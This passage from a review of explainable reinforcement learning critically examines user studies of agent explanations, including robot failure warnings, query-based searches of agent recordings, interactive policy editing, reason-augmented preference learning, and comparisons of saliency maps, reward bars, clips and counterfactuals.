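| Perceived intelligence | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Correct cause: empty bin | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause: moved bin | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive robot did significantly better than the reactive one on every row, and 127 of the 186 people preferred its explanations. But the study doesn't show that earlier timing caused this, because the proactive robot also gave the underlying cause, and hearing that the bin is empty would help a co-worker at any time. The ratings of timing also seem to depend on content. The baseline and reactive messages came at the same moment, yet people rated the timing of the reactive one as more appropriate (4.35 against 3.76). A better test of timing would use the same sentence at two different times.

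The reactive message could also mislead. When the bin was empty, 52% of the people who heard it concluded that the bin contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% for the baseline message. The robot had in fact detected no screw, but someone acting on the reactive message might adjust the camera instead of refilling the bin.

### What a warning has to predict

LeMasurier and colleagues' robot follows a behaviour tree, a hand-written plan made of steps and sub-steps. The researchers added checks to this plan by hand. One repeatedly confirms that the robot's head camera is sending new images, and others test a condition before or after a particular step. When a check fails, the robot can identify which step is at risk.

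A reinforcement-learning agent has no such plan to attach the checks to. Its developers would have to list dangerous conditions themselves, or train a model to forecast failures from the agent's states. The forecast has to come early enough for someone to act on it. It also has to identify the cause, or the user just gets the baseline message earlier.

To explain a surprising action in advance, a system must also predict what the user expects. For example, a passenger needs to hear that the car is about to drop behind a lorry if they have lost track of the route, but not if they know that the exit is near.

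Every video in the study contained a real problem, so nobody heard a false warning. When failures are rare, false warnings can outnumber correct ones. Suppose the car misses its exit on one trip in 100, and a system warns passengers on 90% of those trips and on 5% of the others. In 1,000 trips, it gives 9 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its warnings are correct. Passengers may then start to ignore all warnings.

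How cautious the system should be depends on what the mistakes cost. If a correct warning saves ten minutes and a false one wastes one minute, a warning is worthwhile on average when the probability p of a failure satisfies

$$10p>1-p$$

which means any probability above 9%. If a false warning wastes ten minutes, because the passenger takes over and leaves the motorway, the threshold rises to 50%.

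There can also be good reasons to wait before explaining. Several participants in LeMasurier and colleagues' study pointed out that a robot might first try to solve the problem itself, and one thought a delay made sense for this reason.

### Searching recordings for a behaviour

Warnings cover only the problems that developers anticipated. A user who suspects a different problem needs a way to investigate it. In Amitai and colleagues' ASQ-IT system, the user describes a behaviour and gets video clips of the agent doing it. Someone who can't tell whether the lorry or the exit makes the car move right could ask for scenes with a lorry and no exit, if the system has terms for both.

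Before anyone asks a question, the developers record many runs of the agent in a simulator. An expert then chooses a set of predicates, like those in Hayes and Shah's method, and writes code that tests whether each is true of a frame. For a simulated motorway with four lanes, the predicates give the car's lane and its position relative to other cars, such as "behind". ASQ-IT needs the simulator but no access to the agent's network or rewards.

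The user fills in menus for the start of the clip, the end, and a constraint on what happens in between. Suppose a user wants to see how the car gets from lane 1 to lane 4 when it starts out behind another car and doesn't stay behind one throughout. They choose "lane 1" and "behind" for the start, "lane 4" for the end, and the constraint that "behind" changes. ASQ-IT turns these choices into a formula of *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events:

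$$(\text{lane 1}\land\text{behind})\ \land\ F\,\neg\text{behind}\ \land\ F\,G\,\text{lane 4}$$

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", F means "at some point" and G means "from here to the end". A clip matches if the car is in lane 1 behind another car in the first frame, is not behind a car in some later frame, and is in lane 4 in the last frame.

Suppose the recording contains these seven frames:

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
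|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Behind a car | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

The search reads forwards to frame 6, the first frame where a matching clip could end. It then reads backwards to frame 3, where that clip could start. The user sees frames 3 to 6, and the search continues from frame 7. In both directions it uses an *automaton*, a simple machine that updates its state after each frame, so it doesn't have to try every combination of start and end. In tests, searching took about 0.2 seconds per query, half as long as producing the video.

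The menus came out of pilot studies in which people typed their questions freely. Many were too vague for a search, such as one about a frog that "takes time before jumping on a log" in a version for the game Frogger. Even with menus, the motorway version allows 30,000 queries.

### Looking for a planted fault

Amitai and colleagues first tested whether people without training in logic could understand the queries. They recruited 40 people and excluded two who finished unusually quickly. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions in which they matched queries to clips or to written descriptions. On four of the six, about 90% answered correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint. Participants could therefore read queries fairly well, but recognising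 the right query among four is easier than thinking of a useful one.

The second study tested whether queries help people find a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash. They recruited 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five could watch up to 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The students saw two clips of the fault and proposed possible triggers, then investigated with their tool and gave a final answer. The exact trigger earned 3 points and a partly correct one 1 point.

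| Tool | Students | Average score before using the tool | Average final score | Exact trigger in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ-IT | 8 | 1.0 | 1.88 | 4 |
| HIGHLIGHTS | 5 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1 |

The ASQ-IT group improved and the HIGHLIGHTS group got worse, but they started from very different levels. The scoring also changed between rounds. At first, students could earn 2 points by listing the exact trigger among several guesses. Their final answer had to be a single guess, so they could no longer score 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS students had started with 2 points, compared with one of the eight ASQ-IT students. The groups are also too small for firm conclusions. If the tools made no difference, at least four of the five exact answers would still come from the ASQ-IT group 32% of the time by chance.

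The session recordings show more clearly how the tools differ. One student using ASQ-IT correctly suspected that the trigger was the car being in lane 2 and above another car. The student asked for clips of that combination, then for clips of the car above another one in other lanes, and also tested lane 2 alone. These queries separate causes that occur together in the original clips.

The HIGHLIGHTS students could only watch the next clip and hope it was relevant. Three of them identified the right trigger at some point but gave it up for a more general one. One explained that they needed to refute their idea, and that "watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence".

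### Questions that can only confirm

Being able to ask questions doesn't prevent *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. One student in the ASQ-IT study became more confident in an answer that was only partly right.

ASQ-IT makes it easy to find only confirming evidence, because every clip it returns matches the user's query. Suppose a user suspects that the car always swerves left behind lorries. A query for clips that start behind a lorry and end in the left lane will return up to four examples at a time, even if the car does this in only one encounter out of 100. Leaving the ending open could reveal clips where the car does something else. Displaying how many recorded encounters ended in each lane would also help. If the search finds nothing, the car may never behave that way, or the situation may never have come up in the recordings.

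Like Hayes and Shah's explanations, the queries are limited to what the predicates cover. The lay participants wanted to specify speed and distance from other cars, and to see how the car would react to obstacles or emergency vehicles. Some students suspected triggers that involved speed, which the menus didn't cover. The planted trigger combined two menu items, "lane 2" and "above", so the students could always ask about it. A real fault might depend on speed, and users couldn't describe it with these menus.

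More predicates would help, but an expert has to write them and users have to search longer menus. The lay participants had already asked for fewer options, though they also wanted to express more. Amitai and colleagues suggest that a language model could translate free text into queries. This would make asking easier, but it would not supply the missing predicates and would risk mistranslating questions, as in TalkToModel.

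Asking also takes effort. The students submitted an average of 6.4 queries and watched 30 clips in the last task alone, and the sessions lasted about 45 minutes. Amitai and colleagues accept that static summaries may be better for users who need only a general impression of an agent, and suggest starting with HIGHLIGHTS, then using ASQ-IT to investigate more closely.

### What the EQUAS project learned

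*Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021) looks back on EQUAS, a three-and-a-half-year project in DARPA's explainability programme. The team started with static explanations, mainly of systems that answer questions about images, and found that most of them helped a little.

In one experiment, people learned to tell similar bird species apart. On a later test, those who had trained without explanations scored 71%, those who had seen heat maps of the important regions scored 74%, and those who had seen which region would have to change to turn one species into the other scored 79%. In another experiment, people predicted whether a system would answer a question correctly. A short list of the system's strengths and weaknesses raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.9%, with about 200 people in each group.

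The team then turned to explanations that people could act on. An agent that had to follow written directions through a building showed people five routes it might take, and they picked the one they thought best fitted the directions. Their choices raised the agent's score for following directions from 60.2% to 69.0%, although always picking the best of the five would have raised it to 84.6%. The gain may have little to do with understanding the agent, since a person can match a route to the directions without knowing how the agent produced it.

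Editing worked less well. The team trained an image detector on a single example of a new type of object, such as an aircraft, and showed online workers five of the features it used. The workers picked one for the detector to treat as strong evidence against a match. They made a helpful choice 38% of the time, compared with 20% for random choices. But their mistakes were so harmful that the detector's average F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, changed by only 0.006.

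Ferguson and colleagues conclude that explanations become considerably more useful when people can interact with them. Their numbers support this for choosing between plans, but not for editing by people unfamiliar with the system. They observed that users with some knowledge of the system seemed to do better.

### Editing the agent's reasons

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *Interactive Explanations*, had more success with edits, using a method that retrains the agent after each one. Their agent plays a clone of Super Mario Bros. A user who sees it misbehave pauses the game, goes back to the relevant moment and asks why it took an action or didn't take another.

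The system answers by filling in a template with four parts: two features of the situation, the safety of the action, the action itself and the goal. For example, one answer is that the space ahead is empty and the nearest enemy is far in front, so running right is safe and the agent does it to make progress. The system chooses the features that occur most often with the action in states of roughly the same value. It doesn't test whether those features caused the action. For "why didn't you" questions, it also searches for a feature value that would have led to the action the user suggested.

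If the user disagrees, they change the entries. For instance, they might change the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill an enemy", and pick features that describe where the enemy is. The system then does the following:

1. It builds a small practice environment with the features that the user chose.
2. The agent starts each attempt with the user's action. After the first few steps, it mostly follows its old policy but acts at random 20% of the time. This share rises by 5 percentage points after each failure.
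3. The user's goal is the only source of reward. Practice normally ends when the agent has reached the goal three times.
4. The system computes a new policy from this experience and copies it into the old policy for every state that has the chosen features.

The process takes between 5 and 30 seconds. The edited reason mainly determines where the new behaviour applies, so a careless reason can cause new problems. If a user writes that the lane-changing car should move right because the exit is near, but forgets to mention that the right lane must be clear, the new policy will also replace the old one when a lorry is in that lane. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that edits with contradictory goals can produce unwanted behaviour when they affect similar states.

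The researchers tested the system on 13 people who were not experts in reinforcement learning, using a level on which the agent failed in three places. Twelve of them got the agent through the level, and repairing the three faults took 25 minutes on average. For comparison, they also trained eight new agents with adjusted rewards. Each took three to seven hours to train, and none overcame all three faults.

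Only eight of the 13 people could make all the changes they wanted. Some were limited by the features the researchers had built into the agent's description of the game, much as the ASQ-IT students were limited by their menus. The study also had no group that could submit corrections without reading explanations, so it shows that ordinary users can repair this agent, but not how much the explanations helped. Most users named the action and the goal as the most useful parts.

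### Giving reasons as training feedback

An edit in Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's system changes the policy in selected states. More recent methods use people's reasons to teach an agent what to value. They build on preference learning, in which a person compares two recordings and a reward model learns to score the preferred one higher. The agent then trains to earn high scores from that model.

A comparison alone doesn't show why the person preferred one recording. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue, so the reward model may learn to reward red. Their method also uses the person's reason, such as "because it picks up the large box".

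A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and another network turns each recording into a vector φ. The method splits φ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for size and the second for redness. The recording with the large red box is (3,2), the one with the small blue box is (1,0), and the reason is (1,0). The parts that match the reason are (3,0) and (1,0), and the remainders are (0,2) and (0,0). If both numbers count equally towards the reward, size and redness each account for a 2-point difference. Training pushes the model to explain the preference by the first difference alone. The stricter of two versions also penalises the square of the second difference, here 4, so the model learns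 to stop scoring the boxes by colour. The individual numbers in real vectors don't have such clear meanings, so the method depends on the language model giving similar reasons similar directions.

In the best results, the reward model was 1.5 times as accurate as the comparison methods when the test situations differed from those in training, and agents trained with it did twice as well on new tasks.

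An EQUAS experiment had used a similar idea for questions about images. People marked the important regions in 6% of the training images, and the system learned to rely on the same regions. It scored 46.7% on a test designed to penalise shortcuts, compared with 41.2% for an earlier approach.

In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) use a fixed list of reasons, such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path", instead of free text. The reward model learns to predict both the preferred recording and the reasons the person selected. With 350 comparisons, this raised the success rate of a simulated off-road robot from 67.5% to 77.5%. The robot that scored 67.5% had learned from neither preferences nor reasons, so the gain reflects both together.

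Other methods need less from the user. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes some that find critical states automatically and use them to improve the policy. For language models, *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces an unsatisfactory response to preference data with similar features.

### When the robot asks

The learner can also use an explanation to ask for better feedback. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a robot arm that learns from demonstrations to carry a cup across a table. Suppose the person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at very different distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it, and the demonstrations look the same either way.

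The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares that variation with simulations in which the feature did or didn't matter. It then names the feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop. The person gives more demonstrations with that feature in mind, and the learning algorithm treats them mainly as evidence about that feature.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The table shows how their extra demonstrations changed the quality of what the robot had learned, on a scale from 0 to 1.

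| Before the extra demonstrations | Change in quality |
|---|---|
| The robot named the uncertain feature | +0.021 |
| The robot showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| The robot gave no guidance | −0.018 |

The benefit is small and depends on how the algorithm weights the new demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the explained ones also made the result worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting to all three groups, the differences were no longer significant. But that weighting is justified only if we know what the person was paying attention to, as we do after the robot names a feature. Participants who only watched the robot's behaviour often misjudged which feature was the problem.

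The explanations did not reduce the workload. Five people preferred them, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance. In this study, the robot always named the right feature. If it named the wrong one, people would spend their effort on a feature it had already learned, and the weighting would make the algorithm overestimate how informative their demonstrations were about that feature.

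### Checking whether a correction helped

A correction can also make an agent worse, and in *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) tested whether people notice when this happens. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid with patches of lava, and corrected moves they disagreed with. The system then chose the policy that best matched the corrections from a small set of trained policies. In a group that had to accept every update, 35% of the updates did not improve the agent's average score over 18 boards.

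The other participants saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board where they had made their corrections, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The analysis covered 280 people, including those who did not get to choose between policies.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the familiar board rejected the update only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. People who saw the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. An update can improve the agent on the board the user corrected but harm it elsewhere, and replaying that board shows only the improvement.

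Satisfaction ratings didn't reveal this problem. The two groups were about equally satisfied, and those who saw the familiar board rated the demonstration higher for how well it showed the effect of their feedback. That rating was reasonable, but the demonstration also encouraged them to keep a worse agent.

The successful method would be hard to use outside the experiment, because it chose the most revealing board by using the same scoring rule that participants were trying to apply. A system that learns from corrections usually doesn't know the user's scoring rule, which is why it needs the corrections. It could instead show situations where the old and new policies act most differently, but the largest change in behaviour may not be the one that matters most to the user.

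## What people learn from these explanations

Solomon and colleagues' results suggest that people's satisfaction with an explanation doesn't reliably show whether it helped them, so researchers need to give people a task to find out. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, call an explanation *actionable* if it affects what people do. They object that researchers often call an explanation successful because people rated it highly, although ratings can depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

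### Measures of understanding

The table applies the main measures to the lane-changing car.

| Measure | What the person does | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predicts what the car will do in a new scene | Can be easy to guess, and reveals little about long-term aims |
| Goal | Picks the car's goal from a list | Researchers have to train an agent for each goal |
| Change of state | Alters the scene so that the car overtakes | A counterfactual explanation may already contain the answer |
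| Fault | Names what makes the car misbehave | Researchers have to know the real cause |
| Choice of agent | Picks the better of two cars | Also takes knowledge of the task |
| Ratings | Reports satisfaction, trust or understanding | Records only opinions |

Gyevnar and Towers place the *sub-goal*, such as getting out from behind a lorry, between an agent's next action and its overall goal. Knowing the sub-goal would help developers debug an agent, but there is no objective way to establish the true one, so researchers would have to label scenes by hand. When people and agents work together, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's results and counting conflicts, such as teammates blocking each other. Researchers can also record how long people take, but these times are very noisy.

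Each measure also excludes some explanations. For example, next-action prediction can't fairly test an explanation that states the next action.

### Identifying Pacman's goal

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation on the same task, using four Ms. Pacman agents they had trained with different rewards. One earned points for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, and one for surviving. The fourth lost points for every step it stayed alive, so it learned to lose a life quickly. The researchers included it to see whether people could recognise a goal that makes no sense to a human player.

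Each of the 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation. A question paired a moment in the game with an explanation, and participants had to say which of the four goals the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The explanations were:

- a clip of what the agent did after a similar moment in past play;
- a chart and a written summary of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
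- a sentence stating the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 correct | Correct when confident or very confident | Felt understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-case clips | 53.0% | 44 | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 8 | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 24% | 3.23 |

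If all 100 people had guessed, about five would have got at least three answers right. Across the 400 answers for each explanation, guessing would usually give a score between 21% and 29%, so the results for next actions and saliency maps are no better than guessing.

The reward summaries did better mainly because of one goal. In 50.5% of cases, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life, but they averaged only about 30% on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus sign. To tell the other three apart, they had to work out which goal would produce rewards of the size and frequency shown.

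With the sentences about the next action, participants also identified one goal, survival, correctly 46.5% of the time. They chose survival in 144 of their 400 answers (36%), though, so they would have been right about 36% of the time on that goal even if they had ignored the explanations. Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots.

With saliency maps, people's most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, they most often said that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that the network relied on features other than those people associate with each goal.

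Even with the clips, participants were often confused. They recognised the agent that went for pills and ghosts 69.3% of the time, but the dot-eating agent only 40.5% of the time. More answers about the dot-eating agent named pills and ghosts (46) than dots (41), perhaps because an agent heading for a pill also eats the dots on its way.

The task suits some explanations better than others. "Pacman moves left" is compatible with all four goals, so a low score doesn't mean the sentence is false or useless for other purposes. The clips may also have helped simply because any clip of an agent shows where it goes, rather than because the method searched for similar moments. The study had no comparison group that saw random clips or no explanation, so it shows that people did better than guessing with the clips, but not that the method works better than simply watching the agent.

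### Confidence and felt understanding

Participants were confident or very confident in 408 of their 800 answers about next actions and saliency maps, but only 26% of those 408 were right. With next actions, 21% of the "very confident" answers were right. Confidence matched accuracy better with the clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones.

After each set of four questions, participants rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. They rated the clips and the next-action sentences almost the same, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They rated the reward summaries lowest, possibly because readers need some idea of what a reward is to understand them, yet their accuracy with these summaries was the second highest. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between participants'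 accuracy and either how well they felt they understood the explanations or how easy they found the task.

The survey itself may have caused some of the confusion. Several participants said they found the task or the explanations unclear, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Four questions per explanation are also too few to judge how well any one person understood it.

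### Saliency maps and reward bars together

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) included a group without explanations. The study's 124 participants, none with a background in AI, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars, one saw both and one saw neither. At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted which of four objects the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. Each later prediction therefore tested what they had learned from earlier ones.

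At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four basic points, including that the agent tried to maximise its score and attacked enemies rather than friends. Only the group given both explanations scored significantly higher than the group given neither.

It is hard to tell why the combination worked. People who saw reward bars did significantly better than those who didn't (p = 0.012), and saliency maps had a weaker effect (p = 0.086), but both comparisons include the people who saw the two together. That group also had four rows of saliency maps to look at, while the group with saliency maps alone had one. The benefit may therefore come from having more maps rather than from combining two kinds of explanation.

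The reward bars did reveal a fault in the agent. During training, it sometimes acted at random and hit its own side, so it learned to predict heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking enemies. These predictions were wrong for the finished agent, which no longer acted at random. Only eight participants noticed the fault, and all eight had seen reward bars.

However, no group got better at predicting the agent's actions over the 14 decisions, and the most accurate group changed from one decision to the next. People with reward bars did better when there was an enemy tank, which the agent ignored unless it was the only enemy. But at three other decisions, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. At one of these, a participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health. A participant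 with both explanations tried to consider the agent's own health, which objects were enemies and how healthy they were, and guessed wrong.

That participant had 24 reward bars to look at, each with five saliency maps. According to the earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, people with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Detailed explanations can therefore help people describe an agent's general approach but make it harder to decide which detail matters at a given moment.

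### Adding saliency maps to selected clips

Huber and colleagues also tested adding saliency maps to clips of three Pacman agents. Their algorithm for selecting clips helped people choose the better agent and name the objects that mattered to it, but the maps made much less difference. The object score in the table adds a point for each correct object, subtracts one for each wrong object, and sums the results for the three agents.

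| Clips | Chose the better agent: plain | With maps | Object score: plain | With maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 65% | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| Selected by the algorithm | 70% | 71% | 2.50 | 2.55 |

Huber and colleagues found no significant benefit from the maps. They tested only for improvements, so their analysis did not flag the fall from 1.50 to 0.73. Judging by their figures, a test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035, which would normally count as significant. With random clips, the maps may therefore have misled people about which objects mattered.

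Adding maps to the selected clips may have helped people describe the agents' strategies in their own words. The average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088), mainly because more people noticed that the agents paid attention to the area around Pacman. Anderson and colleagues found a similarly weak effect for saliency maps. Both tentative results come from carefully chosen moments, selected by hand in one study and by an algorithm in the other.

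Many people hardly used the maps. When participants explained their answers about strategy, fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the highlighting, which moved with the video and was hard to follow. An agent whose attention was spread widely had not yet learned what was important, but some people in pilot studies thought it was good because it seemed to be considering more information.

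### Counterfactuals for supervised models

Two 2026 studies help to judge counterfactual explanations, although both used supervised models (which learn from labelled examples) rather than agents or clusters. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) asked 167 people to rate 85 counterfactuals for models that classify mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. They combined ratings of qualities such as plausibility and satisfaction into one score and compared it with seven automatic metrics, including sparsity and proximity.

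Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the seven metrics had correlations with the ratings between −0.1 and 0.1. The seventh, a "trust score" that measures how much closer a counterfactual is to its new class than to any other, had a correlation of 0.31.

Some correlations were stronger within single data sets, but their direction varied between data sets. A metric of how independent the changed features are of one another correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively with those for obesity. No metric correlated significantly with the ratings for heart disease. With only 25 or 30 counterfactuals per data set, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

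Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity, but their rating scale runs from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no". If they kept that order in the calculation, the preferences were the other way round. Either way, a metric that predicts people's ratings for one data set can fail for another. Combining the metrics didn't help much, since most of the combined models predicted the ratings worse than using the average rating would.

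Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, used tasks instead of ratings to test interval counterfactuals, which give a range of values. With an ordinary counterfactual, people might read that the AI would value a house at €50,000 less if it had 85 square metres of living space. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 80 to 90 square metres. They divided 236 people into four groups, which saw either interval counterfactuals, ordinary counterfactuals, scores for the importance of each feature, or no explanation.

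In the first part, participants saw the AI's valuation and estimated the true price. Only the interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. The differences between the explanations were not significant, although Röber and colleagues call intervals superior to the others. On a standardised scale, the improvement over no explanation was 0.16 for intervals, 0.12 for ordinary counterfactuals and 0.10 for importance scores.

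In the second part, participants saw only the details of a house and had to predict the AI's valuation. This directly tested simulatability, and no group did significantly better than the others. Intervals may therefore have helped people use a valuation they were shown without teaching them how the AI arrives at one.

In the last part, participants chose whether to value each house themselves or let the AI do it. The interval group chose the AI significantly more often than the group without explanations when participants could see all ten features, but not when three were hidden. Röber and colleagues treat this choice as a sign of trust. Relying on the AI was usually sensible, because people tended to make larger errors on their own. But everyone worked with the same AI, so the study can't show whether intervals would also lead people to trust a bad one.

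### Why the results conflict

The clearest success comes from a task that closely matched the explanation. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained agents to make coffee in a game with made-up recipes. They then moved, blocked or removed an object so that the agent failed. Seventy people watched videos and snapshots of the failures and chose the cause from 16 combinations of an object and what had happened to it. About half also saw pictures of what the world should have looked like for the agent to act correctly. A network trained to predict earlier states from later ones generated these pictures.

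People with these pictures found the cause 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. They were also more satisfied, trusted the agent more and found the task less demanding, so ratings and performance can rise together.

Gyevnar and Towers see a problem with testing counterfactuals this way, because comparing the two pictures largely answers the question of what has changed. The pictures are useful for finding the change, but the result doesn't show that people could predict the agent's behaviour in other situations. Singh and colleagues had also deliberately trained agents that couldn't cope with change, so all the failures had the kind of cause that the pictures reveal.

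In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) found no such benefit in a game where a person and an agent cook together. The agent first picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then the movements to carry it out. It announced the subtask in text, announced it in speech, or gave no explanation. The explanations were faithful, because the subtask determined the movements, but they made no significant difference to the team's performance among 38 participants. They may have added little because players could already see what the agent was doing.

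Spoken explanations, but not written ones, also weakened people's sense of a bond with the agent. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech made people expect a partner, but this agent only reacts to the current situation. Their participants were mostly experienced gamers, which may also matter. They cite work in Minecraft by Paleja and colleagues, where brief status messages helped novices but explanations made experts perform worse.

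How useful a saliency map is depends on the question. Saliency maps failed to reveal Pacman's goals, but they helped students in Greydanus and colleagues' study to spot agents that relied on hidden hints on the screen. Those agents differed from the others in which parts of the screen they used, which is what a saliency map displays. Reward bars suit questions about trade-offs, and clips suit questions about where an agent tends to go. An overall ranking of explanations would therefore depend on which of these questions the researchers asked.

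### What a fair comparison needs

Researchers can know the right answer to a question about an agent if they train agents on different rewards or plant a fault, as Amitai and colleagues did to test ASQ-IT. The difference they create has to match the question. Huber and colleagues point out that an agent trained to eat power pills might not look at the pills as a person would, so a faithful saliency map could score badly if it is judged against a list of the agent's goals. Training agents that differ in what they look at would be a better way to test saliency maps.

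A comparison also needs a group without explanations, because people can do much better than chance without them. In Singh and colleagues' study, people who did not see the generated pictures were right 26.5% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. In Anderson and colleagues' game, at least 75% of the group without explanations predicted the agent's attack correctly at four decision points, where guessing would give 25%. The group without explanations should see the same scenes as the other groups, for the same length of time. When the explanations are clips of similar cases, it should see random clips of the same length.

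Some of the agents should have goals that people don't expect. If every car in a test has the goal of reaching its exit, a participant who ignores the explanations and assumes this goal will get every answer right. If the cars are instead split equally among four goals (reaching the exit, driving fast, saving fuel and missing the exit), the same participant will be right only 25% of the time. Studies should then report results separately for each goal, because a single average would have hidden how much the reward summaries' results depended on a minus sign.
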